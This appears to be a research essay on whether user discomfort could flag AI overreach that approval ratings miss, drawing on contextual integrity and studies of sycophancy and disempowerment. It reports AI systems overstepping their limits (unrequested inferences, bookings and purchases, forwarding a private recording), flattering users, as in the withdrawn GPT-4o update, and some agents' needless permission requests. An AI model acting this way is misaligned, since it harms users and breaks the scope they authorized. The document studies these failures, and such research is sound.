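# User Discomfort as a Training Signal for Detecting AI Overreach

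## Approval, discomfort and overreach

Companies train AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude partly on human approval. They collect people's judgments of an assistant's answers, usually a thumbs-up or a choice between two drafts, and train the underlying model to give answers that people approve of. Each judgment covers the whole answer, so a user who likes an answer but feels uneasy about what the assistant did to produce it cannot report the unease separately. Researchers who study how people use computers have recorded this reaction for years, using words like "creepy", "intrusive" and "surprising". It is an open question whether developers could use it to find misconduct that approval ratings miss.

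Suppose a user asks an assistant to write an email requesting sick leave. The assistant writes the email, but it also reads the user's old messages, infers that the user has a chronic illness, and books a clinic appointment. The user feels uneasy but gives a thumbs-up because the email is excellent, and the company receives only the thumbs-up.

All of this is plausible. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues point out in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) that a language model can infer a user's role at work, their relationship with their manager and something about their health from a single request for a sick-leave email. AI agents, which take actions as well as write text, already spend money and send messages for their users.

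### What counts as overreach

Overreach is an AI system learning, inferring, disclosing, influencing or doing more than its role and the user's request entitle it to. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define a similar concept, "boundary violation", as an agent going beyond what the user understood they had delegated. They found boundary violations in 261 of 695 publicly documented incidents, but this is limited evidence of how often they happen, since many incidents may never reach the press or incident databases. Their definition depends on the user's understanding, which can be wrong, rather than on what the system is entitled to do. For example, someone who clicked through a permission screen last year may be startled by access they did in fact grant.

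Inference is the least visible kind of overreach. The assistant in the example had to infer some things, such as how formal the email should be, but it didn't need to infer a diagnosis. When Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their chat histories, the users rated 166 of the 215 inferences accurate but considered 23 of those useless for the system to know. One participant, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, saw no reason for it to remember anything about family. In *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026), people with AI romantic partners made a similar distinction. They accepted a partner recalling what they had told it, but one of them thought it would be "a little creepy" if it looked up their address unasked.

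Disclosure passes information to someone who should not have it. In one incident that Wang and colleagues collected, an Amazon Alexa speaker in Portland recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. The couple found out when the employee told them. The clinic booking would also be a disclosure if the assistant gave the clinic its guess at the illness as the reason for the visit.

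Improper influence is harder to identify, because advice is supposed to influence people. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, treats it as a red flag for manipulation if the model is trying to influence someone in a way it would not be comfortable sharing, or that it expects the person would be upset to learn about. This rule of thumb is a discomfort test run in advance on an imagined, fully informed user. Suppose the assistant had found a fear of hospitals in the old messages and worded its reply to play on that fear, so that the user would keep the appointment. The fully informed user would be furious, though the real one might never notice.

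Then there is action. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its rulebook for the models behind ChatGPT, the company tells the assistant that it should "never overstep" by pursuing goals that the instructions neither state nor logically require. It may advise a user on a quarrel with a peer, but it may not message the peer. The rule has no exception for actions that seem to be in the user's best interest, so the clinic booking breaks it even if the user badly needs a doctor. (OpenAI revised the rulebook in August 2026. The changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mostly concern teenagers, unsupported premises and candour about the model's limits.)

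Entitlement extends somewhat past the literal words of a request. Askell and colleagues want Claude to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for better flow in an essay does not want new content, and a user who asks for one bug to be fixed would like to hear about the others but may not want them fixed. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) makes this workable for agents by having an auditor label each action as part of the requested core, a necessary side step, or an expansion of scope. Writing the email is core, looking up the manager's address would be a necessary side step, and the diagnosis and the booking are expansions.

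Users can also give permission after the fact, and the same audit does not penalise an expansion that the user explicitly ratifies during the session. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, still uses the original task as the standard after the user has said yes, and asks separately what the user would have preferred. The audit's rule is better for deciding whether the agent wronged anybody, while Yan's is more useful for finding out what people will agree to.

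Asking permission at every turn is also a failure, even though it would avoid all of this. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of what goes wrong when people delegate work to agents, classifies 81 cases (1.2 percent) as needless requests for permission and 498 (7.5 percent) as unsanctioned expansion of scope.

Overreach differs from both error and poor quality. An assistant may be right about the user's illness and book the correct clinic at a convenient hour, yet still do more than the user asked. A stiff email is poor and an email with the wrong date contains an error, but neither exceeds the request. Overreach also differs from help with a harmful request, such as forging a doctor's note, where the fault lies in doing what the user wanted. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats the risk as one of authorization, not capability, because an agent can finish a harmless task and do damage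 along the way through steps nobody authorized. The categories overlap in practice, since a wrong guess about the user's health would be both an error and an overreach.

Ordinary people seem to make the distinction without help. Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, showed 28 non-experts a scenario in which an AI completes a weather analysis for a military decision and then sends it over the head of the person who asked for it. Twenty judged this bad behaviour. Their complaints about unauthorized action formed a separate theme from those about non-performance, though several people made both about the same act.

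### How approval becomes a training signal

Preference learning usually means training a model towards the responses people prefer. In its standard form, people first compare pairs of answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks by giving each answer a numerical score. Finally, the developer trains the assistant to produce answers that score well, normally with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

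The link between scores and picks is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If answer A has score $r_A$ and answer B has score $r_B$, the chance that a person prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives about 73 percent, and a lead of 2 gives about 88 percent. The developer adjusts the reward model to make the picks people actually made as likely as possible.

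Let A be the assistant's excellent email together with the clinic booking, and let B be a plainer email with nothing added. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a rater values A at +3 for usefulness, +1 for tone and −2 for propriety, and B at +1 for usefulness and 0 for tone and propriety. A totals 2 and B totals 1, so A beats B 73 percent of the time. A third answer, C, gets +1 for usefulness, +1 for tone and 0 for propriety because it doesn't overstep. It also totals 2 and beats B 73 percent of the time. Nobody could tell from those percentages alone that A overstepped and C did not.

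This overstates the problem a little, because a reward model receives the text of the answers and can pick up regularities over many thousands of comparisons. If raters steadily mark down uninvited bookings, it will learn to penalize them. But an assistant can offset that penalty by being useful enough elsewhere. The formula also misses anything both answers share. If A and B both rest on a search through the user's mailbox, the −2 appears in both scores and cancels out. And a rater who sees only the finished email cannot mark down a search that left no trace in it.

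There is some evidence that the ingredients really do move separately. In an experiment at Google DeepMind, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss their relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days, and measured usefulness, appropriateness and creepiness separately. Perceived usefulness rose slightly from day to day. Perceived appropriateness stayed where it was. A thumbs-up would have blended the two. (Personalising the chatbot made no significant difference to any of the three ratings, although participants could tell that it knew things about them. Knowing about the user is evidently not enough to make a system creepy.)

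People also approve overreach when asked directly. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. Participants who reviewed every action approved 40 percent of those seven. Participants who first wrote standing rules, and then reviewed only the actions those rules referred to them, approved 67 percent of the overreaching actions they reviewed. In the first group, 30 of 34 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 of 34 let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Approval therefore gives some information about whether an action is appropriate, but it also reflects convenience, and wrong approvals in this simulation had no consequences.

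Training on user approval reinforces whatever behaviour raises the approval score. If flattery raises it, the assistant learns to flatter, as in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The assistant will also do more uninvited favours if users tend to like them.

### Surprise, intrusiveness and creepiness

People often use "creepy" to describe any kind of discomfort. Three reactions should be distinguished because they indicate different faults, and sometimes no fault.

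Surprise is the gap between what the user expected the system to know or do and what it actually knew or did. It isn't always unpleasant. One participant in the study by Monteiro and colleagues compared the inferences to a journal, and was pleased to learn things from them that were not apparent in the raw chat logs. If the assistant had only pointed out that the user's planned sick day was a public holiday, the remark would have been surprising but not intrusive or creepy.

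Perceived intrusiveness is the judgement that a system has entered a matter where it was not wanted. Familiarity does not remove it. An educator whom Banks interviewed was "constantly" trying to get Microsoft's Copilot assistant out of the way at work and found it "very needy", which expresses annoyance rather than a sense of threat. However, the educator had not expected Copilot in some of the places where it appeared, so the ChatGPT study provides better evidence of intrusion without surprise. Its participants rated twelve inferences as intrusive but unsurprising, and their comfort with these averaged a moderate 3.17 on a five-point scale.

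Creepiness is unease at something that seems to cross a boundary unexpectedly, when the threat is unclear. Monteiro and colleagues place it where intrusiveness and surprise overlap. The 23 inferences that participants rated both intrusive and surprising had a mean comfort of 1.74, against 4.82 for the 82 they rated lowest on both. When participants had both reactions, their objection also shifted from what the system knew to how it could have known it. This is a plausible account of creepiness about information, but participants rated intrusiveness, surprise and comfort, not creepiness itself. The "creepy corner" is the researchers' label for a region of a chart.

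People can also find a system creepy when it hasn't pried into their lives. In *Not Forgotten* (2026), 43 people rated two versions of a humanoid robot head called Kim, one that remembered them and one that didn't. They found the version with memory warmer and more trustworthy, but memory made no measurable difference to how creepy they found Kim (4.19 with memory, 4.23 without). A lifelike face can disturb someone who knows exactly what the machine will do and has told it nothing private. This is about as close as creepiness comes to occurring on its own, since its definition already includes something unexpected.

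The sick-leave user probably has all three reactions: surprise at the booking, a sense of intrusion because the assistant read the messages, and a creepy feeling from not knowing what else it has worked out.

### Approved but uneasy

Approval and discomfort can combine in four ways. Versions of the sick-leave request illustrate each.

| | User at ease | User uneasy |
|---|---|---|
| **User approves** | The assistant writes an excellent email and, as far as the user can tell, does nothing else. | The assistant writes an excellent email, infers an illness from old messages and books a clinic. |
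| **User disapproves** | The email is stiff and far too long. | The email is clumsy and tells the manager about an illness the user never mentioned. |

In the bottom row, the low rating already steers training away from the answer, whatever the cause. A discomfort report would still help there, because the developer could learn from it that the problem with the second email goes beyond its prose. The top left box can also include overreach. If the assistant searched the mailbox and never mentioned it, the user wouldn't know there was anything to be uneasy about, so neither approval nor discomfort can reveal the search.

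In the top right box, the two signals conflict, and training on approval alone rewards the conduct that caused the unease. This box is probably the smaller part of what users approve of, since usefulness and comfort mostly rose and fell together in the ratings that Monteiro and colleagues collected, with a rank correlation of 0.61. But some users do fall into it. One participant explained that if the system saved time and gave answers, they could put aside "being a little creeped out" that it remembered. That person noticed a drawback, weighed it and accepted it, but a thumbs-up would record only the final judgment.

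The participant's remark does not show whether answers that users approve of but feel uneasy about break norms. A person may be uneasy because the assistant broke a rule that people in that setting accept as binding, and may forgive the breach because the help was good. Or the person may be uneasy because the technology is new, or because they forgot that they had connected their mailbox and asked for help with medical appointments, in which case the assistant broke no rule. Telling these cases apart requires a standard for norms that does not depend on anyone's unease, such as Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that privacy is preserved when information flows as the norms of its setting allow. It also requires questionnaires that detect unease without causing it. Researchers could then test whether, among answers that users approve of, those that make them uneasy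 break norms more often than those that do not, and whether the difference is large enough to justify the false alarms.

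## What approval ratings have missed

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Test users had liked it, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because of how it behaved. It flattered people, and according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Sycophancy means telling users what pleases them even when it is untrue or against their interests. The update went against OpenAI's own rulebook, which had discouraged sycophancy before anyone complained.

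Approval ratings were part of the cause of the sycophancy. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, which measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

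An example with invented numbers shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Say a candid answer scores 10 on the main signal and 5 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 4 and 9. If the main signal carries 80 percent of the weight and thumbs ratings carry the rest, the candid answer wins by 9 to 5, and it still wins if the main signal's weight drops to 55 percent. At 30 percent, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5. Either of two 25-point cuts to the main signal's weight would leave the candid answer ahead if tested alone, but the two combined would reverse the result.

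When OpenAI tested the combined model, the offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the update and the company compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between paired answers and usage. But none of the tests required for a launch tracked sycophancy.

OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model, which it calls "vibe checks". Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose the good numbers over their impressions and launched the model. The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. In its review, OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call". It promised to block future launches based on qualitative signals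 even when A/B tests look good, and it planned an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback.

In this case, unease pointed to a broken norm that approval ratings had missed, but the case only weakly supports collecting discomfort reports from the public. The people who felt uneasy were specialists who knew the rulebook well, while the ordinary users in the A/B test seemed happy. The unease was also vague. None of the hands-on testers explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some worried more about the change in tone and style.

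The value of such warnings also depends on how often they are wrong. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If the testers had felt that all of them were slightly off, their feeling about this one would have been nearly worthless. In its account, the company does not report how many warnings proved groundless, so readers cannot tell how reliable the testers had been.

User feedback also contributed to the rollback. OpenAI monitored it among other signals that weekend, but doesn't say whether thumbs ratings or written complaints persuaded it.

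### How flattery affects people who like it

Test users liked the updated GPT-4o, but an A/B test doesn't measure how a model affects the people who like it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

Two of the experiments used dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers picked four cases in which the forum had ruled against the writer and GPT-4o had taken the writer's side. Participants imagined being the writer and read a reply that either endorsed the writer's actions or agreed with the forum. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, 800 people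 discussed a real conflict of their own over eight turns with a live chatbot, which the researchers had set to either endorse or disapprove of users' actions.

The table gives the estimated effect of the endorsing version, compared with the disapproving one, on seven-point scales.

| Outcome | Dilemmas, tone varied | Dilemmas, stated author varied | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
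| Willingness to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief of having been in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants rated the flattering version higher in all three experiments, so a developer choosing by ratings would pick it. Participants also trusted it more, but it left them surer of themselves and less willing to apologize or make amends. When they wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75 percent of those who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received endorsement.

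A question about discomfort probably would not have caught this. Cheng and colleagues do not report unease as an outcome, but Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that participants rated the flattering and the disapproving AI as equally objective. People who think a flattering AI is objective have little reason to feel uneasy. Part of the reason for the mistake is that the models seldom told users outright that they were right. When one user asked whether they had been wrong to pretend to a girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed, the model called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told Stanford that users know models flatter them but don't know that the flattery makes them more self-centred and more morally dogmatic.

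General suspicion of AI did not protect participants from flattery. In an experiment that varied the stated author of replies, all of which an AI had written, participants rated the quality of replies labelled as human 0.64 points higher. But the label did not change how far the flattery swayed them.

The experiments had no neutral version, because participants in trials often read neutral replies as approving. The gap in ratings may therefore come partly from people disliking criticism. This hardly matters for training, since disliking criticism and liking flattery push a model in the same direction. A bigger limitation is that only the participant described the quarrel in the live chats. Some participants may have been in the right, in which case the endorsement was correct. The Reddit dilemmas did have an outside verdict, and the effects on participants' judgment were larger there.

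People who ask an AI about a quarrel are quite likely to get an answer that flatters them. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 widely used models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than human advisers did. On 2,000 posts where a Reddit forum had judged the writer to be at fault, the models took the writer's side 51 percent of the time.

### Conversations that users rated highly

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public site for its Claude models. The study looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will lead a user to form false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. For example, an assistant that confirms a user's theory about being under surveillance creates the potential for a false belief,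 whether or not the user comes to hold it.

One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one graded the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential. In Anthropic's summary of the research, severe potential for false beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for borrowed value judgments in 1 in 2,100, and for actions against the user's values in 1 in 6,000. Moderate or severe cases made up roughly 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 percent of those about software.

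The researchers then applied the same grading to 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave 79.8 percent of these conversations a thumbs-up. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than that average, whether the potential involved beliefs, value judgments or actions. Sharma and colleagues reason that if users had noticed the risk and disliked it, their ratings would have shown it.

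The baseline is so high that flagged conversations could exceed it by 20 points at most, and timing may explain part of any gap. The share of thumbs-up ratings rose from 72.8 percent in December 2024 to 83.7 percent in October 2025, and flagged conversations became more common over the same months, particularly after May 2025. Because flagged conversations are weighted towards the later months, their approval rate could exceed the average for the whole period by up to about four points even if users were indifferent to disempowerment. Subject matter is a less likely explanation, since the researchers found the same pattern in every domain.

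The data have other weaknesses. People who leave ratings are self-selected, and each rating covers a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The automatic grader fell within one level of human graders more than 95 percent of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, especially when the analysis depends on the line between mild and moderate.

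Developers seldom train a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to draw disempowering answers from an assistant, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to pick the best answer from larger and larger batches. The reward model's scores have more influence on the result in a larger batch, so if it had favoured disempowering answers, it would have picked them more often as the batches grew. Their share barely changed in either direction, so the reward model did not reproduce the apparent preference of Claude's users for disempowering answers, but it did not counteract that preference either.

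None of this measures overreach directly, because in most of these conversations the user had asked for what the assistant did. Anthropic stresses that people sought these answers out, with questions such as "what should I do?" and "am I wrong?". An assistant oversteps any reasonable role when it declares an absent boyfriend a narcissist, because it cannot know that, but it may only be doing its job when it drafts a message to him on request. The study is therefore better evidence that approval ratings miss risks to users than that they miss broken norms.

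### Regret

Sharma and colleagues also searched for conversations in which the harm seemed to have happened already. A user might say they regretted sending a message the assistant wrote, or describe acting on a false belief the assistant had confirmed. In the main sample, they found signs of harmful beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and of harmful actions in 0.018 percent. They found no such cases of distorted value judgment in that sample, but they did find some among the rated conversations.

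Users rated conversations "substantially lower" than the baseline when they had acted against their own values or adopted a value judgment that was not theirs, but they still rated conversations above the baseline when they had come to believe something false.

The low ratings often came with regret. In about 50 cases that the researchers summarized together, people had sent messages written or coached by Claude to partners, former partners and relatives. Many regretted it immediately, and a typical remark was "it wasn't me". Such discomfort can come after the user has rated the response. Suppose someone asks for a message to a former partner, thinks the draft is excellent and gives it a thumbs-up, then sends it and is blocked. The thumbs-up was sincere, and the developer will learn of the regret only if the user returns to the conversation to express it. Many people presumably never do,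 so the researchers regard their counts of actual harm as a lower bound.

False beliefs are harder to detect, because people cannot regret being deceived while they still believe what they were told. Users who had adopted conspiracy theories with Claude's encouragement thanked it for showing them the truth. Some then ended relationships or lost money, and most of them went on believing. They would answer a question about discomfort the same way on the day of the conversation and a month later. Any unease they feel is about the people they think are watching them.

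The contrast in the ratings is partly an artefact of how the researchers identified the cases. The signs of a harmful action often include regret, and people who express regret tend to leave a thumbs-down. Likewise, one sign of a newly adopted false belief is an enthusiastic remark to the assistant, which tends to come with a thumbs-up. Users who sent a disastrous message and kept quiet about it don't appear in the group. The study is therefore weak evidence of how often harm leads to regret. It does establish that harmful conduct sometimes causes discomfort after the rating and sometimes causes none that a developer could collect.

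### In defence of approval ratings

Approval ratings are plentiful and easy to collect. About 114,000 of the Claude conversations in the sample had a thumbs-down, which users gave unprompted and with a click. OpenAI's expert testers, by contrast, had to spend a significant amount of time with each new model before they had the impression that one of them felt slightly off.

A thumbs-down is also fairly reliable. Even in its account of the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI said that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong", and the low ratings from Claude users who regretted their actions are consistent with this. Nearly all the failures in this section involve positive ratings, so a developer could reasonably keep treating a thumbs-down as evidence of a fault while giving less weight to a thumbs-up, at least for personal advice, where the risks are concentrated.

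A more serious objection is that the ratings may have missed nothing, because users may know they are handing over a decision and want to. Sharma and colleagues accept that the high ratings could reflect a robust human desire to defer, and they do not consider deference harmful in itself. Patients, for example, defer to doctors. People who use chatbots every day may even feel that deferring gives them more control. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) bases the claim in its title on an ethnographic study of 51 daily users.

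In one of the artificial conversations in the reward-model test, it is one in the afternoon and the user has a report due at five, a pile of laundry and an empty stomach. They tell the assistant that they can't think straight and ask it to decide for them. One answer orders them to stop and eat, then work on the report for 45 minutes. The other also tells them to eat before going back to the report, but adds that they know their own situation best and asks which option sounds more doable. The researchers' grader labelled the first answer disempowering, though many hungry people would prefer it. The reward model scored it 0.838 and the other −0.139, which would give the first answer a 73 percent chance of winning a comparison if the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

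Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that this grader sometimes graded answers with identical advice differently because one included a phrase like "but you know best". Their scheme for real conversations has a similar tendency, since it counts a pattern of asking "what should I do" towards a moderate rating. Some of the flagged conversations that users rated highly may have been good help.

This defence works only when users know what they are giving up. The person with the report knows that the assistant is deciding about lunch. The participants in the Stanford experiments thought they were getting an objective opinion about a quarrel and had not agreed to be flattered. People who let Claude write to their partners are a harder case. They chose to hand over the writing and could read every word before sending it, but many still felt afterwards that the message was not theirs.

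## Deciding whether a norm was broken

Many people who sent messages that Claude had written felt afterwards that something had gone wrong, but that feeling cannot establish whether Claude overstepped. Suppose 100 users report discomfort, and the people checking the reports mark a norm as broken whenever the user was uneasy. They will confirm all 100 reports, even if the unease had nothing to do with what the assistant did. To test whether discomfort indicates overreach, the checkers must judge the assistant's conduct without knowing how anyone felt about it. If they then find a broken norm behind 60 of the 100 reports, but in only 10 of 100 similar conversations that drew no complaint, the reports are useful for detecting overreach.

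Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers such a standard for information, though she sometimes treats feelings as evidence of a breach. In *Privacy in Context* (2010), she maintains that people's indignation and discomfort at information systems "invariably can be traced" to breaches of norms. A checker who took this literally would have to find a breach behind every complaint. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), she writes more cautiously that people commonly respond to breaches with surprise or anger, and that her theory predicts unease when companies derive previously unknown facts about people. Researchers can test that prediction if they identify the norms without relying on the unease.

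### Settings and flows

*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) introduced the theory to explain how surveillance in public places can violate privacy even though anyone could have seen what the cameras record. In Nissenbaum's account, privacy depends on whether information belongs in the setting where it is shared, not on secrecy or control over one's data. A patient who describes symptoms to a doctor has lost no privacy, because that information belongs in that conversation. The patient would not expect to discuss their salary there, an example from *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005).

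The norms that govern a flow of information come from its setting, which is a part of social life, such as healthcare, education or employment, with its own roles, activities and purposes. Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, defends this reading of "context" against companies that took the word to mean a technology platform, an industry or a business model. If the business model is the context, a company's own practices determine what its customers may expect of it. The setting of the sick-leave email is therefore employment, and also healthcare when the illness is involved, rather than "using ChatGPT".

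Judging an information flow requires five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes. Transmission principles include confidentiality, consent, notice, need, legal compulsion and sale. A description that omits a parameter is ambiguous. For example, nobody can say whether "the assistant shared health information" describes a violation without knowing whose information it was, who received it and on what terms.

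The user asked for an email in which an employee tells their manager, in confidence, that they are unwell and will be away on Thursday. The assistant only drafts the text, so the employee is both the sender and the subject of the information. The table changes one parameter at a time and compares the result with the norms of an ordinary office, where managers need to know who is absent but not why.

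| Parameter changed | New flow | Comparison with the usual norm |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The user's clinic tells the manager that the user is unwell. | Departs. Clinics do not discuss patients with employers unless the patient agrees. |
| Recipient | The email goes to the whole department. | Departs. Colleagues learn that someone is away, but the person decides whether to tell them about an illness. |
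| Subject | The user tells the manager that a colleague is unwell. | Depends on whether the colleague asked the user to pass it on. |
| Type of information | The email names the user's chronic illness. | Departs. The manager needs the dates, not the diagnosis. |
| Transmission principle | The assistant sends the same sentence before the user has approved it. | Departs. Employees decide when to report their own illness. |

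### When a departure is justified

A departure from the norm creates only a presumption that something is wrong, which Nissenbaum calls a prima facie violation. If every departure counted as a violation, any new practice would be wrong under her theory, however useful it was. The next step is therefore to evaluate whose interests the new flow serves and harms, how it affects values such as fairness and freedom, and whether it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old norm did. The established norm stands unless the new practice is shown to be morally superior.

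The question about purposes is the distinctive part. Doctors in many places must report certain diseases to public health officials, even though this departs from strict confidentiality. *Privacy in Context* defends the practice as supporting the values of healthcare itself, rather than by arguing that other people's interests outweigh the patient's. The same reasoning usually favours confidentiality, because patients who fear that their records will reach an employer may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers their own health and other people's.

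Naming the chronic illness in the email fails this evaluation. The user risks being passed over for work, and the manager can arrange cover without knowing the diagnosis. Sick leave exists partly so that ill people stay at home, and employees who expect their boss to learn their diagnosis may come in ill instead. If the user instead cooked in a hospital kitchen and had a contagious stomach infection, naming it would let the manager protect the patients, so disclosure would pass. The kitchen may already require cooks to report such infections, in which case naming the infection would follow the norm and need no evaluation. The assistant could still suggest the disclosure and leave the decision to the cook.

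The assistant's guess about the illness is harder to classify, because the user had given it access to the mailbox and no information seems to have flowed anywhere. Nissenbaum's 2019 article discusses a similar case, in which the American retailer Target analysed customers' purchases to identify those who were pregnant. Nissenbaum argues that norms attach to the type of information and its recipient, however the recipient came by it. This rejects the reasoning companies prefer, that a shop entitled to the purchase records is also entitled to whatever it can work out from them. If people accept that Facebook knows their sexual orientation only when they post it, Facebook departs from the norm by calculating it from their friendships. Likewise, permission to search a mailbox for the manager's address is not permission to work out a diagnosis. Nissenbaum even suggests that the norms for pregnancy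 might apply to the vitamin purchases that reveal it.

In practice, a checker can judge only the inferences that leave a trace, such as a remark in the answer, a saved memory or an action like the clinic booking. A language model may infer a lot about a user's health without leaving one.

### Collecting norms with vignettes

The verdicts in the table rest on assumptions about what offices are like. To gather evidence for a norm, researchers usually ask people to rate how appropriate the events in short scenarios, called vignettes, are. The parameters vary randomly and independently across the vignettes, so a statistical model can estimate how much each parameter contributes to the ratings. Nissenbaum ran two large studies of this kind with Kirsten Martin and reports that all five parameters affected people's ratings.

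The results for chatbots look quite different. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 people in the United States who used ChatGPT at least monthly. Each participant read 30 vignettes in which somebody received their ChatGPT conversations. The vignettes varied seven factors:

- the recipient, such as a hospital, an insurance company or a government agency
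- the recipient's location
- the purpose
- which conversations the recipient got
- whether the company had asked for consent, only informed the user, or done neither
- whether the conversations were anonymous
- whether the company had removed identifying details

These make about 10,000 possible vignettes, and the survey collected 9,000 pairs of ratings. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how appropriate each use of their data was and, separately, how much it would concern them. The separate questions are useful here because a rating of concern is close to a discomfort report and would be a poor standard for judging one.

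Only the safeguards had a detectable effect on appropriateness. Not informing people lowered it by 4.2 points compared with asking for consent in advance. Leaving identifying details in lowered it by 2.0 points, and not anonymising the conversations lowered it by 1.4. The recipient (such as a hospital or an insurance company), the purpose (such as research or advertising), the type of conversation and the location had no significant effect.

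These effects are small. For a flow to an American hospital that wants to improve people's experience of AI, the model estimates a rating of about 41 with every safeguard in place, already on the inappropriate side of the midpoint, and about 34 with none. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of 31. Telling people about the collection worked about as well as asking for their consent; the difference was 0.4 points and not significant. Tran and colleagues stress the value of consent, but their results support notice at least as strongly.

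If people really do respond much the same way whoever the recipient is, that is a problem for Nissenbaum, who considers the recipient essential. Replacing the hospital with an insurance company changed appropriateness by 0.3 points with a standard error of 1.1, so the sample was large enough to make an effect much larger than 2.5 points unlikely. Tran and colleagues suggest that people may object to any sharing of chatbot conversations, whoever receives them. Participants may also have skimmed. In a pilot, the researchers required at least five seconds on each vignette, but they dropped the rule because the survey then took notably longer and participants liked it less. Presumably, then, many participants had been spending less than five seconds on a paragraph with seven details that varied, and skimming would shrink every effect.

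The vignettes also always made the participant the subject and never named a sender. They concern conversations leaving the chatbot, so they do not show what an assistant may infer from a mailbox. In a more relevant part of the survey, participants were asked whether they would give chatbots access to their email in exchange for more personalised answers. The average response was 17 out of 100, and offering a subscription worth $200 a month raised it only to 25. However, this measures what people would agree to for themselves, which may differ from the rules they think everyone should follow.

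Surveys are slow, so a developer might ask a language model to predict people's answers instead. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested how well nine models could do this, using the answers of 1,000 people from five earlier surveys, including the one by Tran and colleagues. Each model received a description of a person's background, experience with AI and attitudes to privacy, then predicted that person's answers about sharing data. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched 40.4 percent of the answers, and neither larger models nor more reasoning helped much. The test did not measure whether models are better at predicting a population's average view, which is closer to a norm.

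### A standard for actions

Contextual integrity does little to help decide whether the clinic booking broke a norm. To make the booking, the assistant gave the clinic the user's name and phone number, which clinics ordinarily receive from people who book. One could argue that the transmission principle was wrong because patients normally choose to contact a clinic themselves, but that argument does not generalise. When OpenAI's Operator agent bought a dozen eggs for $31, the shop received the journalist's card details in the usual way, and he complained about the $31 charge.

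Actions need a standard of their own, based on the authority the user gave. Four questions cover most of it:

1. What did the user ask for?
2. What does the task require?
3. Can the user undo the action, and at what cost?
4. Who else does it affect?

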